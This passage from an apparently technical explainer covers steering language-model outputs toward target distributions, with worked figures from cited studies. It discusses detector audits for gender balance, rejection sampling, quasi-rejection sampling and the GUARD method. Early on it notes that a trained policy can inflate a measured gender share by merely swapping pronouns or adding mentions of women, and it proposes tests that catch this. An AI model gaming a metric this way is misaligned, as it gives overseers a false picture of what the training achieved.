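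People should therefore label a sample from the trained model, and the trainer should recompute the error rates from those labels. Checking with a second classifier that wasn't used in training takes less work, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the first.

Even a detector that counts perfectly may count the wrong thing. Because the gender feature counts pronouns, a policy can raise the measured share of women by writing more biographies of women, but also by replacing "he" with "she" in an otherwise unchanged text, or by adding a sentence about a man's mother. And the target itself keeps the base model's way of portraying women. Several tests look beyond the pronouns:

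- Ask readers who each biography is about, without showing them the detector's answer. This catches men's biographies that mention women.
- Within one profession, compare how often women's and men's biographies mention a spouse, children or appearance. Detecting a difference between 15% and 10% takes about 700 biographies of each gender.
- Remove names and pronouns, then train a classifier to guess the gender from the rest. If it succeeds as often as it did on the base model's texts, the portrayals probably still differ as much as before.
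- Exchange the names and pronouns in a text and compare the policy's probabilities for the two versions. This measures how strongly the policy links a profession or a phrase to one gender.

### Correcting the shares by rejection

A trainer can also close the gap after training by discarding some of the texts the model writes. In the gender-only case, this works without any training. If we keep all of the base model's biographies of women and a random one in 12.5 of its biographies of men, the two groups become equally common. We keep about 14.8% of the drafts, so the model has to write 6.8 drafts on average for each text we keep.

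This is rejection sampling, in which we draw a text x from a proposal q and accept it with probability P(x)/(βq(x)), where β is at least as large as P(x)/q(x) for every text. The accepted texts follow the target exactly, and the acceptance rate is Z/β. Here β = 12.5 and Z = 1.852, which gives the 14.8% acceptance rate.

The trained policy is a more efficient source if only the shares matter. Its drafts are 36.7% women, so keeping all the women's biographies and 58% of the men's makes the shares equal and retains 73% of the drafts. Any mismatch within each gender remains. Exact rejection sampling from the policy would correct both mismatches, but it requires an upper bound on P(x)/π(x) over all texts, and nobody knows one for a trained network. If a bound exists, it may be so large that the sampler would reject almost every draft.

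### Quasi-rejection sampling

*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* drops the requirement for an upper bound. Its method, quasi-rejection sampling (QRS), lets the user choose any positive β and accepts a text with probability

min(1, P(x)/(βq(x)))

The accepted texts then follow the distribution proportional to min(P(x), βq(x)). Texts whose ratio P(x)/q(x) is below β have the right probabilities relative to each other, while texts with a ratio above β remain too rare. The total variation distance from the target is at most the target's total probability for those texts with a ratio above β.

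Suppose the target assigns 50%, 30% and 20% to three kinds of text, and the proposal assigns 50%, 49% and 1%. With Z = 1, the results are:

| β | Acceptance rate | Share of the third kind | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 1.2% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 17% | 5.9% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 9% | 11.1% | 0.09 |
| 20 | 5% | 20% | 0 |

At β = 20 the method becomes ordinary rejection sampling, which is exact. The user can also set a minimum acceptance rate and let the algorithm find the largest β that meets it.

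The main test with mixed constraints used the policy that Khalifa and colleagues had trained to write about scientists, half of them women. In a new sample of a million texts, 69.0% were about scientists, 27.3% about women and 19.6% about women scientists. The next table compares QRS with two simpler methods, whose rows are calculated from the published shares, assuming λ is accurate.

| Method | Drafts per accepted text | Scientists | Women |
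|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without rejection | 1 | 69.0% | 27.3% |
| Policy, rejection by profession and gender only | 2.6 | 100% | 50% |
| Policy with QRS | 10 | 99.7% | 44.8% |
| Policy with QRS | 1,000 | 99.8% | 49.5% |
| Base model, exact rejection sampling | about 360 | 100% | 50% |

Rejection by profession and gender is the obvious choice for someone who only needs the right shares. QRS is meant to match the whole target distribution, including the rest of the biographies' content. With ten drafts per text, its total variation distance from the target was still 0.27. With 1,000 drafts it came very close to the target, but exact sampling from the base model takes less compute at that point.

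QRS is more useful when the base model almost never passes the test. For "Wikileaks", exact sampling from GPT-2 accepts about one draft in 10,000. With a DPG-trained policy as the proposal, QRS reached a very low total variation distance at a much higher acceptance rate. Prompting GPT-2 with text such as "Here is what I know about Wikileaks:" also gave a usable proposal without training, but none of the five prompts tested did as well as the trained policy.

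Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2022), in *An Approximate Sampler for Energy-based Models with Divergence Diagnostics*, the journal version of this work, stress that QRS lets users estimate how far its samples are from the target, which most samplers based on random walks don't. But the estimate uses importance weights for texts from the proposal, so it has the blind spot described above. If the proposal gives part of the target zero probability, no value of β recovers that part. A network's own token probabilities are never exactly zero, but common generation settings keep only the 30 or so most likely tokens and set the rest to zero.

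### Guaranteed generation

Kim and colleagues' method for filtered targets, GUARD, combines training with the simplest kind of rejection. It trains a policy towards the target, samples from the policy and discards every text that fails the test, so all the remaining texts pass.

Training alone can't guarantee that the model never generates a forbidden token, because every token keeps some probability. Blocking those tokens during generation does guarantee it, but the resulting distribution doesn't match the target. For example, if a text must not contain "malaria", the filtered target makes openings about mosquitoes less likely, since many of them lead to the word. Blocking only the word leaves those openings as likely as before.

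Kim and colleagues also prove that in some cases no practical language model can match the filtered target. For example, a base model might write a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a filter might keep only the outputs with correct solutions. A model that matched this target would begin only solvable puzzles, so its token probabilities could be used to check quickly whether any given puzzle was solvable. This is impossible if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. The theorem concerns specially built cases, and it doesn't show that a model can't match a target for a particular word or topic.

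The policy's forward KL is the sum of ln(1/share), where share is the fraction of the policy's samples that pass the filter, and the mismatch with the target among passing texts. The first term determines how many samples GUARD needs per accepted text, and the second determines how closely its output matches the target. Rejection removes the first term from the output's forward KL and leaves the second unchanged. The policy's forward KL is an upper bound on both terms, so DPG, which reduces it, is a natural way to train the proposal.

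In one experiment, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, had to include the word "amazing" in 30-token texts. In the other, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories had to give a story with a sad opening a very happy last sentence.

| Task | Base model's acceptance rate | GUARD's acceptance rate | Drafts per accepted text, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 0.23% | 41.6% | 435 and 2.4 |
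| Happy ending | 0.5% | 30.6% | 200 and 3.3 |

For "amazing", the accepted texts were 0.63 nats from the target. For comparison, Kim and colleagues built a sampler that adds the word at the end if it hasn't yet appeared. Its texts also always pass, but they were 6.06 nats from the target.

Training for this task used 800,000 samples. Counting only drafts, the trained model saves that many after producing about 1,850 accepted texts. Someone who needs only a few hundred texts is better off filtering the base model's output, which also gives the exact target.

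The best results came from a warm start. Kim and colleagues first prompted the base model to include the word, fine-tuned it on the outputs that passed and then switched to DPG. This avoids the slow early phase in which almost no sample passes. Prompting without DPG also gave a high acceptance rate, but at the expense of variety:

| Accepted texts containing "amazing" | Self-BLEU, word pairs | Self-BLEU, five-word sequences | Similarity in meaning |
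|---|---|---|---|
| Exact target | 0.315 | 0.032 | 0.365 |
| GUARD with DPG | 0.342 | 0.040 | 0.372 |
| GUARD with a prompt only | 0.438 | 0.156 | 0.488 |

Lower values mean more variety. The word "amazing" also tended to appear near the beginning of the prompted texts, but fairly evenly throughout the texts from the target and from DPG.

More computation during sampling can bring the accepted texts closer to the target. Kim and colleagues compared QRS with independent Metropolis–Hastings, starting from a deliberately poor policy whose filtered output was about 2 nats from the target. Metropolis–Hastings keeps a current text, draws a new one from the policy and moves to it with a probability that depends on the ratio of their importance weights. To halve the divergence, QRS needed 1.36 times as many drafts as GUARD, and Metropolis–Hastings needed 10 times as many. To reduce it by 90%, QRS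 needed almost 10 times as many and Metropolis–Hastings 50 times as many. These figures may be too optimistic, because the divergence was measured only on which of ten positions in the text "amazing" appears in, and so misses any other differences from the target.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) continues the work on rejection methods. But no sampler can correct a filter's mistakes, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 0.5% of a model's stories end happily, and the filter accepts all of these along with 0.5% of the others. Then about half of the accepted stories don't have a happy ending.
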